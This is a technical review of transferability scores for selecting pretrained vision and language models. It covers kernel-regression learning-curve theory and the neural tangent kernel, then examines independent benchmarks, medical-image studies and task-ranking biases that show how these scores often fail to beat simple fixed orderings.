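Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average error of kernel ridge regression on new inputs after training on $n$ examples. In slightly rearranged form, it is

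$$E(n)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_i a_i\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+n\eta_i}\right)^2+\sigma^2\gamma\right],$$

$$\kappa=z+\kappa\sum_i\frac{\eta_i}{\kappa+n\eta_i},\qquad \gamma=n\sum_i\frac{\eta_i^2}{(\kappa+n\eta_i)^2}.$$

The quantities describe the whole population of inputs instead of one sample:

- $\eta_i$ is the $i$th eigenvalue of the kernel over the population. In a large sample, the corresponding eigenvalue $d_i$ is about $n\eta_i$.
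- $a_i$ is the part of the target function's variance along the $i$th eigenfunction, which is the population version of an eigenvector. It plays the role of the label share $c_i$.
- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, and $z$ is the ridge penalty.
- $\kappa$ is the effective penalty. It exceeds $z$ because the many directions that are still too weak to learn act as additional regularisation.
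- $\gamma$ is roughly the number of directions already learned, divided by $n$. As it approaches 1, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes the error very large.

The fraction $\kappa/(\kappa+n\eta_i)$ is the part of direction $i$ not yet learned, and it falls to one half when $n=\kappa/\eta_i$. If $\kappa$ stayed fixed, a direction whose eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller would need a hundred times as many examples.

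Suppose one model's kernel has 10 strong directions, each with eigenvalue 0.05, and 1,000 weak ones, each with eigenvalue 0.0005. Another model's kernel has 100 directions, each with eigenvalue 0.01. The table gives the errors from the formula, without noise or ridge penalty, for target functions spread evenly over the named directions. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| | Uneven kernel, target in strong directions | Uneven kernel, target in weak directions | Uneven kernel, half in each | Even kernel |
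|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.31 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Error, 20 examples | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Error, 50 examples | 0.04 | 1.10 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Error, 500 examples | 0.0002 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0 |

With the uneven kernel, 50 examples are plenty if the target lies in the strong directions, but they make the error higher than with no examples if it lies in the weak ones. The last two columns show that alignment alone can't predict which case will have the lower error at every sample size. The half-and-half case has a higher alignment than the even kernel and a lower error with 20 examples, but the even kernel has the lower error with 50, and its error is zero with 500.

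Canatar and colleagues measure how well a kernel matches a task with a curve, $C(k)$, the share of the target's variance in the $k$ directions with the largest eigenvalues. For two tasks with the same eigenvalues and noise level, if one task's curve is never below the other's, that task has the lower relative error at every sample size $n$. If the curves cross, which task has the lower relative error can depend on $n$.

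They tested the formula on handwritten digits, with a kernel derived from a two-layer network. The eigenvalues were almost the same for telling 0s from 1s as for telling 8s from 9s, but $C(k)$ rose faster for 0s and 1s. The error on that task fell faster too, and the predicted curves for both tasks closely matched the measured ones. The derivation assumes a very large number of examples, but in these experiments the formula was accurate on average with just a few. With noisy labels, it correctly predicted that adding examples can temporarily increase the error.

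### Adding the noise level

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels*, object that neither alignment nor $C(k)$ takes the noise level into account. They propose the effective span dimension, which is the number of directions worth estimating at a given level of noise. Sort the directions by eigenvalue, largest first. The effective span dimension is the smallest $k$ for which

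$$\sum_{i>k}a_i\ \le\ k\,\tau^2,$$

where $\tau^2$ is the error variance in estimating one coefficient, roughly the label noise divided by $n$. The left side is the error from ignoring all directions after the $k$th, and the right side is the error from estimating the first $k$.

For the half-and-half case, the dimension is 10 at $\tau^2=0.05$ and 202 at $\tau^2=0.002$. For the even kernel, it is 17 and 84 at the same two values. The uneven kernel is therefore better when data are scarce or noisy, and the even kernel when they are plentiful, which agrees with the learning curves.

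Dongming Huang and colleagues prove that, among all targets with a dimension of at most $K$, the best estimator's worst-case error is $K\tau^2$ up to a constant factor. The result requires no assumption about how quickly the eigenvalues fall. However, the dimension depends on the true target function, so users cannot calculate it directly from their data. Huang and colleagues suggest estimating it with standard methods for choosing the number of principal components, but they don't test this as a way of ranking models.

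### The neural tangent kernel

One way to account for changes in the body is to approximate fine-tuning by a linear model in all the weights. If the weights $w$ stay close to their pretrained values $w_0$, the network's output is approximately

$$f_w(x)\approx f_{w_0}(x)+\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This is a linear head on a new set of features, namely the gradients $\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)$, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Their kernel matrix,

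$$\Theta_{ij}=\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x_i)\cdot\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x_j),$$

is the neural tangent kernel. Under gradient descent on the squared error, the remaining error along each eigenvector of $\Theta$ shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Fine-tuning that stops early therefore favours the large eigenvalues, much as a ridge penalty does.

The tangent kernel $\Theta$ equals the ordinary kernel $FF^\top$ plus a term from the body's weights, because the gradient of the output with respect to the head's weights is the feature vector $\phi(x)$. The second term depends on the new head's initial weights. If they were all zero, the term would be zero too, because changes in the body would not affect the output. A score based on $\Theta$ therefore depends on an arbitrary, usually random, initialization.

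In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) measured how much of the benefit of fine-tuning this approximation captures. They fitted linear models using either the last-layer features or the tangent kernels of ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, and compared the models' test errors with those of full fine-tuning.

| Target task and network | Last-layer features | Tangent kernel | Full fine-tuning |
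|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The tangent kernel closed between two thirds and five sixths of the gap between a linear head and full fine-tuning, so in all four cases it approximated fine-tuning much better than the frozen features did.

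### Predicting error on real networks

Wei and colleagues then tested whether anyone could predict the error of these kernel regressions from the training data alone. The learning-curve formula needs the eigenvalues of the whole population, and those of a sample approach them slowly when there are many more weights than examples. They therefore used generalised cross-validation, a method from 1978, and proved that it approximates the formula under an assumption from random matrix theory. The estimate is

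$$\text{GCV}=\frac{\text{training error}}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i\frac{z}{z+d_i}\right)^2}.$$

When the kernel is flexible enough to fit almost any labels, the denominator is small, so a low training error can still give a high estimate. As $z$ goes to 0, the estimate for the four-point example approaches 0.18 for model A and 0.40 for model B, close to their leave-one-out errors of 0.15 and 0.35.

Wei and colleagues compared predicted and actual errors for five combinations of network and dataset, over many sample sizes and ridge penalties, and found correlations between 0.979 and 0.999. A prediction that used the eigenvalues but not the labels was much less reliable, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.98. The size of the fitted weights correlated negatively with the actual error, between −0.48 and −0.79, although theoretical bounds often imply that larger weights mean a larger error.

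These correlations are computed separately for each network and dataset, so they show that the theory correctly describes how error changes with more data or a different penalty, but they don't test whether the theory can choose the best of several models. The errors are also squared errors from regression with a fixed kernel, not the error rates of fine-tuned classifiers.

Pretraining helped in these experiments because the labels lay much more in the directions with large eigenvalues than they did for untrained networks. This was true even though the eigenvalues of pretrained networks fell more slowly, which means more directions mattered in describing the images. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR100, ten times as much data reduced the squared error by about 25% with pretraining and by only 3% without it. Estimates based on the eigenvalues and the position of the labels predicted both rates closely.

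### Label-gradient alignment

In *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021) turned the tangent kernel $\Theta$ into a transferability score. They started from $y^\top\Theta y$, which approximates how fast the training error falls at the beginning of fine-tuning. Normalising it gives an alignment between the tangent kernel and the labels, which they call Label-Gradient Correlation. They also proposed Label-Feature Correlation, which replaces $\Theta$ with the ordinary feature kernel and takes less compute.

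The argument that fast training implies good performance on new data is fairly weak. Deshpande and colleagues cite a bound on the test error that depends on $y^\top\Theta^{-1}y$, and they prove that a low value of $y^\top\Theta^{-1}y$ implies a high $y^\top\Theta y$, but the reverse does not follow. If half of the labels' content lies on a very large eigenvalue and half on a very small one, both quantities are high, and training starts fast but takes a long time to finish. The bound is also doubtful in practice, as Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge. Without a ridge penalty, $y^\top\Theta^{-1}y$ is the squared size of the fitted weights, which had the wrong sign in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

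Another weakness of the normalisation is that it subtracts the average entry of the kernel matrix, whereas centred alignment subtracts the average feature vector. Cortes and colleagues had already warned that centring the entries has no direct connection to linear prediction. If we add 5 to model A's feature, the alignment with this normalisation is 0.20 instead of 0.9.

Deshpande and colleagues tested both scores on 30 networks of two designs, pretrained on eight datasets that ranged from aerial photographs to food. The target tasks included textures, flowers, flood images and defects in magnetic tiles. To save time, they used at most 25 images per class, computed gradients only for the last convolutional layer, and compressed them to 10,000 numbers.

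A user who tried networks in the order given by either score would find the best one in fewer than 7 attempts on average, compared with 15.5 for a random order. LEEP did about as well. The feature version had the highest average Spearman correlation with fine-tuned accuracy of all the methods tested, so the gradients did not improve on the features. This is weak evidence against the tangent kernel because the gradient version used only one layer's gradients, in compressed form.

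The table gives the computing time as a multiple of the time needed to fine-tune one ResNet-101.

| | All training data | 20 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 30 networks with gradients | 8.65 | 15.26 |
| Scoring 30 networks with features | 0.41 | 1.09 |
| Scoring 30 networks with LEEP | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning the three networks ranked highest by gradients | 3.89 | 3.40 |
| Fine-tuning all 30 networks | 48.17 | 41.67 |

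Calculating the gradient scores took more than twice as long as fine-tuning the three selected networks. The gradient scores would therefore have to be clearly more accurate than the feature version to be worth using.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to language models. It gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, and uses properties of the tangent kernel to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will work. The prediction depends on the kernel staying nearly constant, which does not always happen. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (2025), the alignment between tangent kernel and labels rose while the small language model BERT-small learned to classify 1,024 film reviews as positive or negative. Alignment measured before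 training can therefore underestimate how well the kernel will suit the task by the end of training.

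## How well the scores rank models in practice

Most scores ranked first in the papers that introduced them, but independent comparisons give lower and less consistent results. For example, TransRate's average weighted Kendall correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was 0.81 when Huang and colleagues used it to rank 13 ImageNet networks, but 0.20 when Singh and colleagues used it to rank 11 such networks.

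### The usual test and a ranking that ignores the data

Many papers use roughly the same test, with eleven networks pretrained on ImageNet: four ResNets, three DenseNets, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, and two small networks designed for phones, MobileNet and MNASNet. Networks within the ResNet and DenseNet families differ mainly in depth. ResNet-34 has 34 layers, for example, and ResNet-152 has 152. Researchers fine-tune every network on every dataset with 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, keep the combination that does best on validation images, and rank the networks by test accuracy.

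Singh and colleagues used this test to compare six scores with a fixed model ranking that doesn't depend on the target dataset: ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, MobileNet, MNASNet. The table gives the weighted Kendall correlations.

| | Bhattacharyya | TransRate | SFDA | H-score | N-LEEP | LogME | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
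| Aircraft | −0.12 | 0.14 | −0.22 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR10 | −0.02 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Textures | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Food | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Pets | −0.15 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

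Using the same fixed order of networks for every dataset matched or beat every score on every dataset. This works because the networks rank in nearly the same order each time. ResNet-152 came first on eight of the ten datasets whose rankings Singh and colleagues plot, and the two networks designed for phones were consistently at the bottom.

The figure of 0.91 probably overstates what a user could achieve with prior knowledge. Singh and colleagues describe the order as a simple rule based on size and alternating between the two main families, but size alone does not produce it. Inception v3 has about 27 million weights, more than DenseNet-201's 20 million, but ranks ninth. In the LogME experiments, which used a similar pool, always choosing Inception v3 would have lost only 2.7 percentage points in total over nine datasets. Someone who had seen only those results would have ranked it much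 higher. The finding is still a serious objection to the test, because if one order fits all the datasets, the test can't show whether a score matches networks to tasks.

Singh and colleagues (2026) removed four of the larger ResNets and DenseNets one at a time, arguing in *How NOT to benchmark your transferability estimation metric* that real users choose among networks of similar size. With seven networks left, every score had a correlation below 0.6 on every dataset except textures and pets. Three of the four removed networks usually finished at the top, so the remaining pairs are harder to order, though Singh and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the scores do worse with fewer candidates.

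The drop on any single dataset is weak evidence, because correlations over so few networks are noisy. If a score is worthless, its plain Kendall correlation over $M$ models has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2M+5)}{9M(M-1)}},$$

which is 0.23 for eleven models and 0.32 for seven.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether a large gap between two scores means a large gap in accuracy. They correlated the difference in score with the difference in accuracy across all pairs of networks. The correlation was weak for nearly all scores. On pets, a LogME difference of 0.09 could go with an accuracy difference of either 2.5 or 0.5 percentage points. A score can fail this test and still rank models perfectly, but the failure matters to a user deciding whether a higher-scored network is worth its extra running cost.

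Fixed hierarchies also occur in tests of other kinds of vision model. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison of object detectors in which one detector won four of five tasks, and a comparison of vision transformers in which one transformer won eight of eleven. They recommend testing the scores on pools of similarly sized networks, with one from each family, and on datasets where different networks win.

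### Which choices change the winner

Three years earlier, Agostinelli and colleagues had studied how much the comparison between scores depends on the test setup. They varied the pool of models, the target dataset and the measure of agreement in two settings. In the first, they trained one network design on each of 17 datasets for semantic segmentation. Each dataset then served as the target for every possible pool of 11 from the 16 networks trained on the other datasets. In the second, they used every possible pool of 14 from 19 ImageNet networks of different designs, with nine classification datasets as targets. With four measures of agreement, the two settings give about 715,000 setups.

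To find which choice matters most, they took pairs of setups that differed in only one respect, ranked the five scores by how well they performed in each setup, and calculated the Kendall correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 would mean the change never affects the ranking.

| What changes | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of agreement | 0.53 | 0.69 |
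| Pool of models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The target dataset had the largest effect in both settings, so a comparison on a handful of datasets is weak evidence about others. These figures may understate the effect of the model pool. Any two pools of 11 drawn from the same 16 networks have at least six networks in common, whereas the target datasets don't overlap. The pools are also far more alike than a pool of ResNets and a pool of transformers would be.

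No score was best in both settings. The next table gives the percentage of setups in which each score did best, first averaged over all four measures of agreement and then using only one, the top-scored model's accuracy relative to the best model's.

| | Segmentation, all measures | Segmentation, top choice | Classification, all measures | Classification, top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56 | 49 | 17 | 53 |
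| N-LEEP | 4 | 2 | 73 | 30 |
| H-score | 18 | 42 | 3 | 11 |
| Bhattacharyya | 13 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| LEEP | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

N-LEEP ranked last in segmentation but first in classification. In classification, it usually ordered the whole pool better than LogME did, but LogME more often had the best top choice.

Agostinelli and colleagues recommend averaging over many setups to reach stable conclusions. Their own averages cover 715,000 setups, but these all reuse the results of 443 combinations of network and target dataset, so they provide less evidence than 715,000 independent setups would. A score with a high win rate may also be inaccurate, because the best of five scores can still be poor.

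### More varied pools

Users of public repositories choose among models that differ in both design and pretraining data. Bolya and colleagues used a pool with four designs and eight pretraining datasets. They included a baseline that adds a network's number of layers to the logarithm of the number of source and target images, without using the images themselves. The networks have up to 50 layers, so depth affects this score far more than the amount of data does. The table gives average Pearson correlations with fine-tuned accuracy.

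| | Both vary | Only the design varies | Only the pretraining data varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and data size | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| LEEP | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| H-score | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Logistic classifier | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Depth predicts accuracy fairly well when models differ in design, but it is almost useless when they share a design and differ in pretraining data. The two simple classifiers work equally well in both cases. The standard test varies only the design, so these findings limit how far the fixed-order result generalises.

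Reducing every network's features to 32 principal components raised H-score's correlation from −0.05 to 0.56, which suggests that unequal numbers of features had been its main problem. Adding network depth to the prediction improved all the methods, taking LEEP from 0.11 to 0.27 and the logistic classifier from 0.62 to 0.69. Bolya and colleagues proposed a new score, PARC, which checks whether images with different labels have dissimilar features. It reached 0.53 alone and 0.70 with both feature reduction and depth, barely above the logistic classifier's 0.69 with depth. On a harder pool of 65 models, 33 of them downloaded from public collections, PARC reached 0.52 and nearest neighbour 0.51.

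Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, used a pool closer to the one Singh and colleagues recommend. It has eleven ImageNet networks, mostly medium-sized and from different families, including four transformers. Alongside the published scores, they tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each held-out image from its 200 nearest neighbours among the other training images. These are the average weighted Kendall correlations over 12 target datasets, calculated from their published results.

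| Score | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-LEEP | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| NCTI | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.49 | −0.05 | 0.83 |
| LogME | 0.37 | −0.26 | 0.75 |
| LEEP | 0.26 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| SFDA | 0.21 | −0.37 | 0.80 |
| TransRate | 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.38 |
| H-score | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.55 |

The results for N-LEEP and nearest neighbours seem to contradict Singh and colleagues' claim that no existing score is reliable among networks of similar size. But Sorkhei and colleagues did not test a fixed order of the networks, so these correlations may partly reflect which networks are generally good. Nearest neighbours did not beat N-LEEP here, but it was the only one of 24 methods with a positive correlation in all the study's experiments, including those that varied the pretraining data or the target task.

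Sorkhei and colleagues also tried to predict the relative gain from pretraining, which is the difference in accuracy between the pretrained network and the same design trained from scratch, divided by the pretrained network's accuracy. They applied the same formula to the scores. The average correlation with the gain was 0.49 for nearest neighbours, 0.45 for H-score, −0.12 for N-LEEP and −0.47 for NCE. The formula may explain some of the negative correlations. NCE and N-LEEP are never positive, so dividing by the score reverses the sign, and a larger estimated gain gives a lower prediction.

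*Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) uses the eleven network designs of the usual test but also includes versions trained on four smaller datasets instead of ImageNet. It compares LogME and SFDA with ETran, which combines a discriminant analysis like SFDA's with an estimate of how familiar the target images are to the network, and with a new score that needs no target labels. Computing the new score involves training the network for two epochs (passes through the data) on the source classifier's predictions for the target images, then measuring how much the distribution of its weights changes. A smaller change counts as better.

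The table gives average weighted Kendall correlations, recalculated from the results for individual target datasets, excluding cases where the source and target are the same.

| Pretraining data | ETran | SFDA | LogME | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Caltech101 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Caltech256 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
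| Flowers | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

All four scores did worse when the networks were not pretrained on ImageNet, except for SFDA on the flowers dataset. Kazemi and colleagues report that their score did best for both CIFAR100 and Caltech101. The Caltech101 claim depends on an average of 0.21 for SFDA, but the published values for individual datasets average 0.32, slightly higher than the new score's average.

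SFDA's 0.50 with ImageNet is also well below the 0.71 that Shao and colleagues reported when they introduced the score, even though Kazemi and colleagues took the fine-tuned accuracies from that earlier benchmark. Differences in how the two groups calculated the score are a likely cause. Singh and colleagues mention such inconsistencies when they recommend that researchers publish their code, scores and fine-tuned accuracies.

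Kazemi and colleagues limited the pool to progressively smaller networks and found that all the scores did worse, though the weight-change score was more stable than the others. Scores based on frozen features predicted the results of head-only training no better than those of full fine-tuning, even though head-only training also leaves the features frozen. Over the five sources, LogME averaged 0.32 for head-only training and 0.35 for full fine-tuning. However, the head-only training lasted just two epochs, so the reference ranking may partly reflect how quickly each head learned.

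### Medical images

Labelled medical images are scarce and look very different from ImageNet photographs, so a reliable way to choose a model would be especially useful for medical tasks. Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks*, tested seven scores on ten ImageNet networks and three tasks: classifying brain tumours, breast tissue and skin lesions. They trained 2,250 models, covering 75 combinations of settings for each network and task. LogME was among the best scores for brain tumours (Kendall correlation 0.58) and breast tissue, but its correlation for skin lesions was negative. They advise practitioners not to rely on transferability scores for medical images yet.

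Three tasks and ten networks are not enough to show that the scores are worthless. With ten networks, a score with no predictive value would have a correlation between −0.49 and 0.49 about 95% of the time. Nearly all of the published correlations for these three tasks lie in that range. A moderately useful score could easily have a negative correlation on one task in three.

Chaves and colleagues had more success at predicting accuracy on images from other sources, such as skin lesions photographed with smartphones. NCE and LEEP worked very well on two of the three datasets. But this test does not help anyone choose a network to fine-tune, because it used networks already fine-tuned for the same diagnosis and the labels of the new images. The source and target classes were the same, so NCE and LEEP largely measured whether the network's predictions were correct.

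Claßen and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on which images are sampled. They drew five samples at each of five sizes (5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%) from each medical training set, keeping the class proportions the same. Rankings varied most for the smallest samples. With 5% of the breast ultrasound images, LogME ranked the network pretrained on blood cells first for four samples and last for the fifth, while LEEP ranked it last for all five. H-score's rankings were the least stable overall. SFDA sometimes gave every network the same score. This is a known problem when there are more features than images per class, because SFDA's projection can then collapse each class to a single point.

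Their reference rankings were unstable too. The blood-cell network ranked third by AUROC after fine-tuning on the full breast ultrasound training set, but sixth and tenth after fine-tuning on two different 5% samples. The scores agreed poorly with the reference rankings whether models were ranked by accuracy or by AUROC. This answers a possible objection to the earlier study by Chaves and colleagues, which used balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) even though most scores aim to predict ordinary accuracy.

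Tang and colleagues obtained similar results on 3D scans. Across five tasks that predict a diagnosis or outcome for a whole patient, the average Kendall correlation with fine-tuned performance was 0.05 for LogME, −0.02 for H-score, −0.04 for N-LEEP and −0.19 for the Bhattacharyya score. Averaging LogME over four layers raised its correlation to 0.11. H-score, N-LEEP and the Bhattacharyya score need classes, so for the regression tasks they had to divide the outcomes into five groups, which discards the order within each group.

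### Poor scores or models too close to rank

A low correlation can mean that a score is poor, or that the models perform so similarly that their order is mostly chance. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence for the second explanation. Its own score ranked models in the wrong order on blood cells and colon tissue, where the best and worst sources differed in AUROC by only 0.004 and 0.007, respectively.

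Comparing reference rankings with each other is one way to separate the two explanations. If two rounds of fine-tuning on different samples produce unrelated rankings, no score can predict both. Claßen and colleagues published the results for two 5% samples of each dataset. The Kendall correlation between the two AUROC rankings is 0.02 for breast ultrasound, no better than between random orders, and 0.67 for blood cells. We can therefore conclude little about the scores from their low correlations on small breast ultrasound samples, but their low correlations on blood cells are harder to attribute to unstable reference rankings.

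The choice of measure can also hide real differences between networks. The 12 networks fine-tuned on all the blood-cell images were nearly tied by AUROC, but their accuracies ranged from 90.4% to 97.4% on 3,421 test images. Sampling error in a test set of that size is well under one percentage point, so at least the best and worst networks differ in accuracy.

Training itself adds noise. On the largest of the abdominal organ datasets, the ImageNet network reached 81.0% accuracy after fine-tuning on all 34,561 images, and 81.8% and 78.2% after fine-tuning on the two 5% samples. Because accuracy hardly improved with twenty times as much data, the fine-tuning runs seem unreliable. Claßen and colleagues note that networks trained only on these organ datasets outperformed all of their fine-tuned ones.

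In the standard ImageNet test, by contrast, noise can't explain the scores' failures. The fixed order has a weighted correlation of 0.91 with the reference rankings, so the networks finish in a predictable order, but LogME's correlation is only 0.57. Noise can't explain the failures on the 3D scans either. For four segmentation tasks, Tang and colleagues ranked the 23 candidates by their results on other tasks. This order had a Kendall correlation of 0.49 with the reference ranking, compared with −0.11 for LogME.

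### Discarding weak candidates

Defenders of transferability scores can reply that a score is useful even without an exact ranking if it removes weak candidates and leaves a few good ones to fine-tune. This requires much less precision than finding the best model. Suppose that eleven models have normally distributed accuracies and scores, with a Kendall correlation of 0.4. The model with the highest score is then the best one only about a third of the time, but the best model is among the six highest-scored nearly nine times out of ten.

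Some evidence suggests that rank correlations can undervalue a score that is good at picking the best model. In the original LogME experiments, the average correlation was 0.67, but picking the top-scored network lost only 3.1 points in total over nine datasets compared with the best available choice. The results by Agostinelli and colleagues also show that the score with the best overall ranking often does not make the best first choice.

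The argument only works if the score discards models better than a user could without it. In the standard test, anyone can drop the two networks designed for phones and keep ResNet-152. Tang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by basing their fixed order of models for each task only on results from other tasks. Their score, InsightRank, compares models in pairs and uses a different property of the features for each kind of pair. For example, between two convolutional networks, it prefers the one whose features more often lie closer to the correct class average. CC-FV is an older score designed for segmentation. The last column gives the Dice points lost on average by fine-tuning only the three highest-ranked candidates. Dice measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 100.

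| Four segmentation tasks | Kendall | Weighted Kendall | Loss with three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightRank | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Fixed order from other tasks | 0.49 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| CC-FV | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.25 |
| Bhattacharyya | −0.19 | −0.05 | 1.12 |
| LogME | −0.11 | −0.06 | 1.53 |
| H-score | −0.10 | −0.06 | 1.53 |
| Three models at random | – | – | 1.75 |

The Bhattacharyya score had the worst correlations, except for a near tie on the weighted measure. Its shortlist was still as good as the fixed order's and included the best model on two of the four tasks. LogME and H-score did only slightly better than a random choice. InsightRank was the only score with a clear advantage over the fixed order.

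The evidence for InsightRank is still limited. Tang and colleagues chose its rules on other segmentation tasks and kept these four for evaluation, but two of the four have unresolved problems with their annotations. Some of the rules are also hard to justify in advance. When comparing a convolutional network with a transformer, InsightRank ranks the one whose features separate the classes by a smaller margin higher, although most scores treat a larger margin as better.

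On the seven segmentation tasks with complete timing records, fine-tuning all 23 candidates took 1,820 hours of computing. Extracting features from every candidate and fine-tuning InsightRank's three choices took 258 hours, not counting the time spent calculating the score. Almost all of this saving comes from fine-tuning three models instead of 23, so a fixed or random shortlist of three would save about as much time.

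## Comparing tasks instead of models

Most of the tests in the previous section compare models on a fixed dataset. The reverse problem is to predict which tasks a given model will learn well. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a robot that can pick up a few objects and has to choose which object to learn to pick up next. Predicting which tasks a strong model will learn well when trained on a weaker model's labels has the same form. A score that ranks models correctly on every task can still rank tasks incorrectly, because the same value may correspond to different fine-tuning performance on different tasks.

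### Class count and imbalance

Suppose a source classifier gives the same probabilities to every input. Its predictions then say nothing about the target labels, so the LEEP predictor can only use the class frequencies, and LEEP equals minus the entropy of the labels:

$$\text{LEEP}=-H(Y),\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y \hat P(y)\log\hat P(y)$$

With $K$ equally common classes, a useless model has a LEEP score of $-\log K$, which is −0.69 for two classes and −2.30 for ten. A score of −0.80 is fairly good on a ten-class task, since it corresponds to a typical probability of 45% for the correct class, but it is lower than a useless model's score on a balanced two-class task.

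Classes of unequal size raise both the score and the accuracy, a problem that rare attributes can also cause for NCE. If one of two classes is five times larger than the other, a useless model has a LEEP of −0.45, compared with −0.69 for equal classes, and always guessing the larger class is right 83% of the time. Using VGG19, an ImageNet network, on subsets of CIFAR100, Ibrahim and colleagues found that NCE, LEEP and N-LEEP fell as the number of classes grew and rose as two classes became more unequal.

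H-score and LogME have the opposite bias. They tend to give higher scores to tasks with many classes, because the maximum H-score is $K-1$ and the LogME of a head with zero weights grows as $\tfrac12\log K$.

Agostinelli and colleagues measured how much the number of classes matters. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and built 100 target tasks from each of four datasets, first by sampling between 2% and 100% of the classes and then by always sampling half. As a baseline, they ranked the tasks by number of classes alone, fewest first. The table gives average weighted Kendall correlations with fine-tuned accuracy.

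| | Number of classes varies | Number of classes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| N-LEEP | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| LEEP | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Number of classes | 0.87 | – |
| H-score | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| LogME | −0.78 | 0.46 |

The number of classes predicted accuracy almost as well as the best scores did. Sorkhei and colleagues found the same on subsets of three datasets of birds, scenes and objects, where LEEP and the class count both had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

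Some of the drop in the second column also occurs because two random halves of a dataset share about half their classes, which makes these tasks more alike and harder to rank. This similarity can't explain why LogME went from strongly negative to better than LEEP. Agostinelli and colleagues recommend keeping the number of classes fixed when testing scores, which makes the test fairer but doesn't help a user whose tasks have different numbers of classes.

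### Relative accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues propose changing the quantity that the score should predict. They argue that 60% accuracy means more with ten classes than with five, so they measure the gain over random guessing. For balanced classes, they define relative accuracy as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/K}{1/K}=K\cdot\text{accuracy}-1.$$

They also normalise NCE, LEEP and N-LEEP by the label entropy, so that LEEP, for example, becomes $1+\text{LEEP}/H(Y)$. They test these changes on 50 tasks drawn from CIFAR100, each with 2 to 100 classes, and retrain only the head. The table gives Pearson correlations with relative accuracy.

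| | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LEEP | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| LEEP, normalised | 0.66 | −0.73 |
| N-LEEP | −0.93 | −0.94 |
| N-LEEP, normalised | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| LogME | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| H-score with shrinkage | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The choice of accuracy measure reverses the result. In a similar test with ordinary accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 for LEEP. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that earlier work wrongly presented NCE and LEEP as leading scores for comparing tasks.

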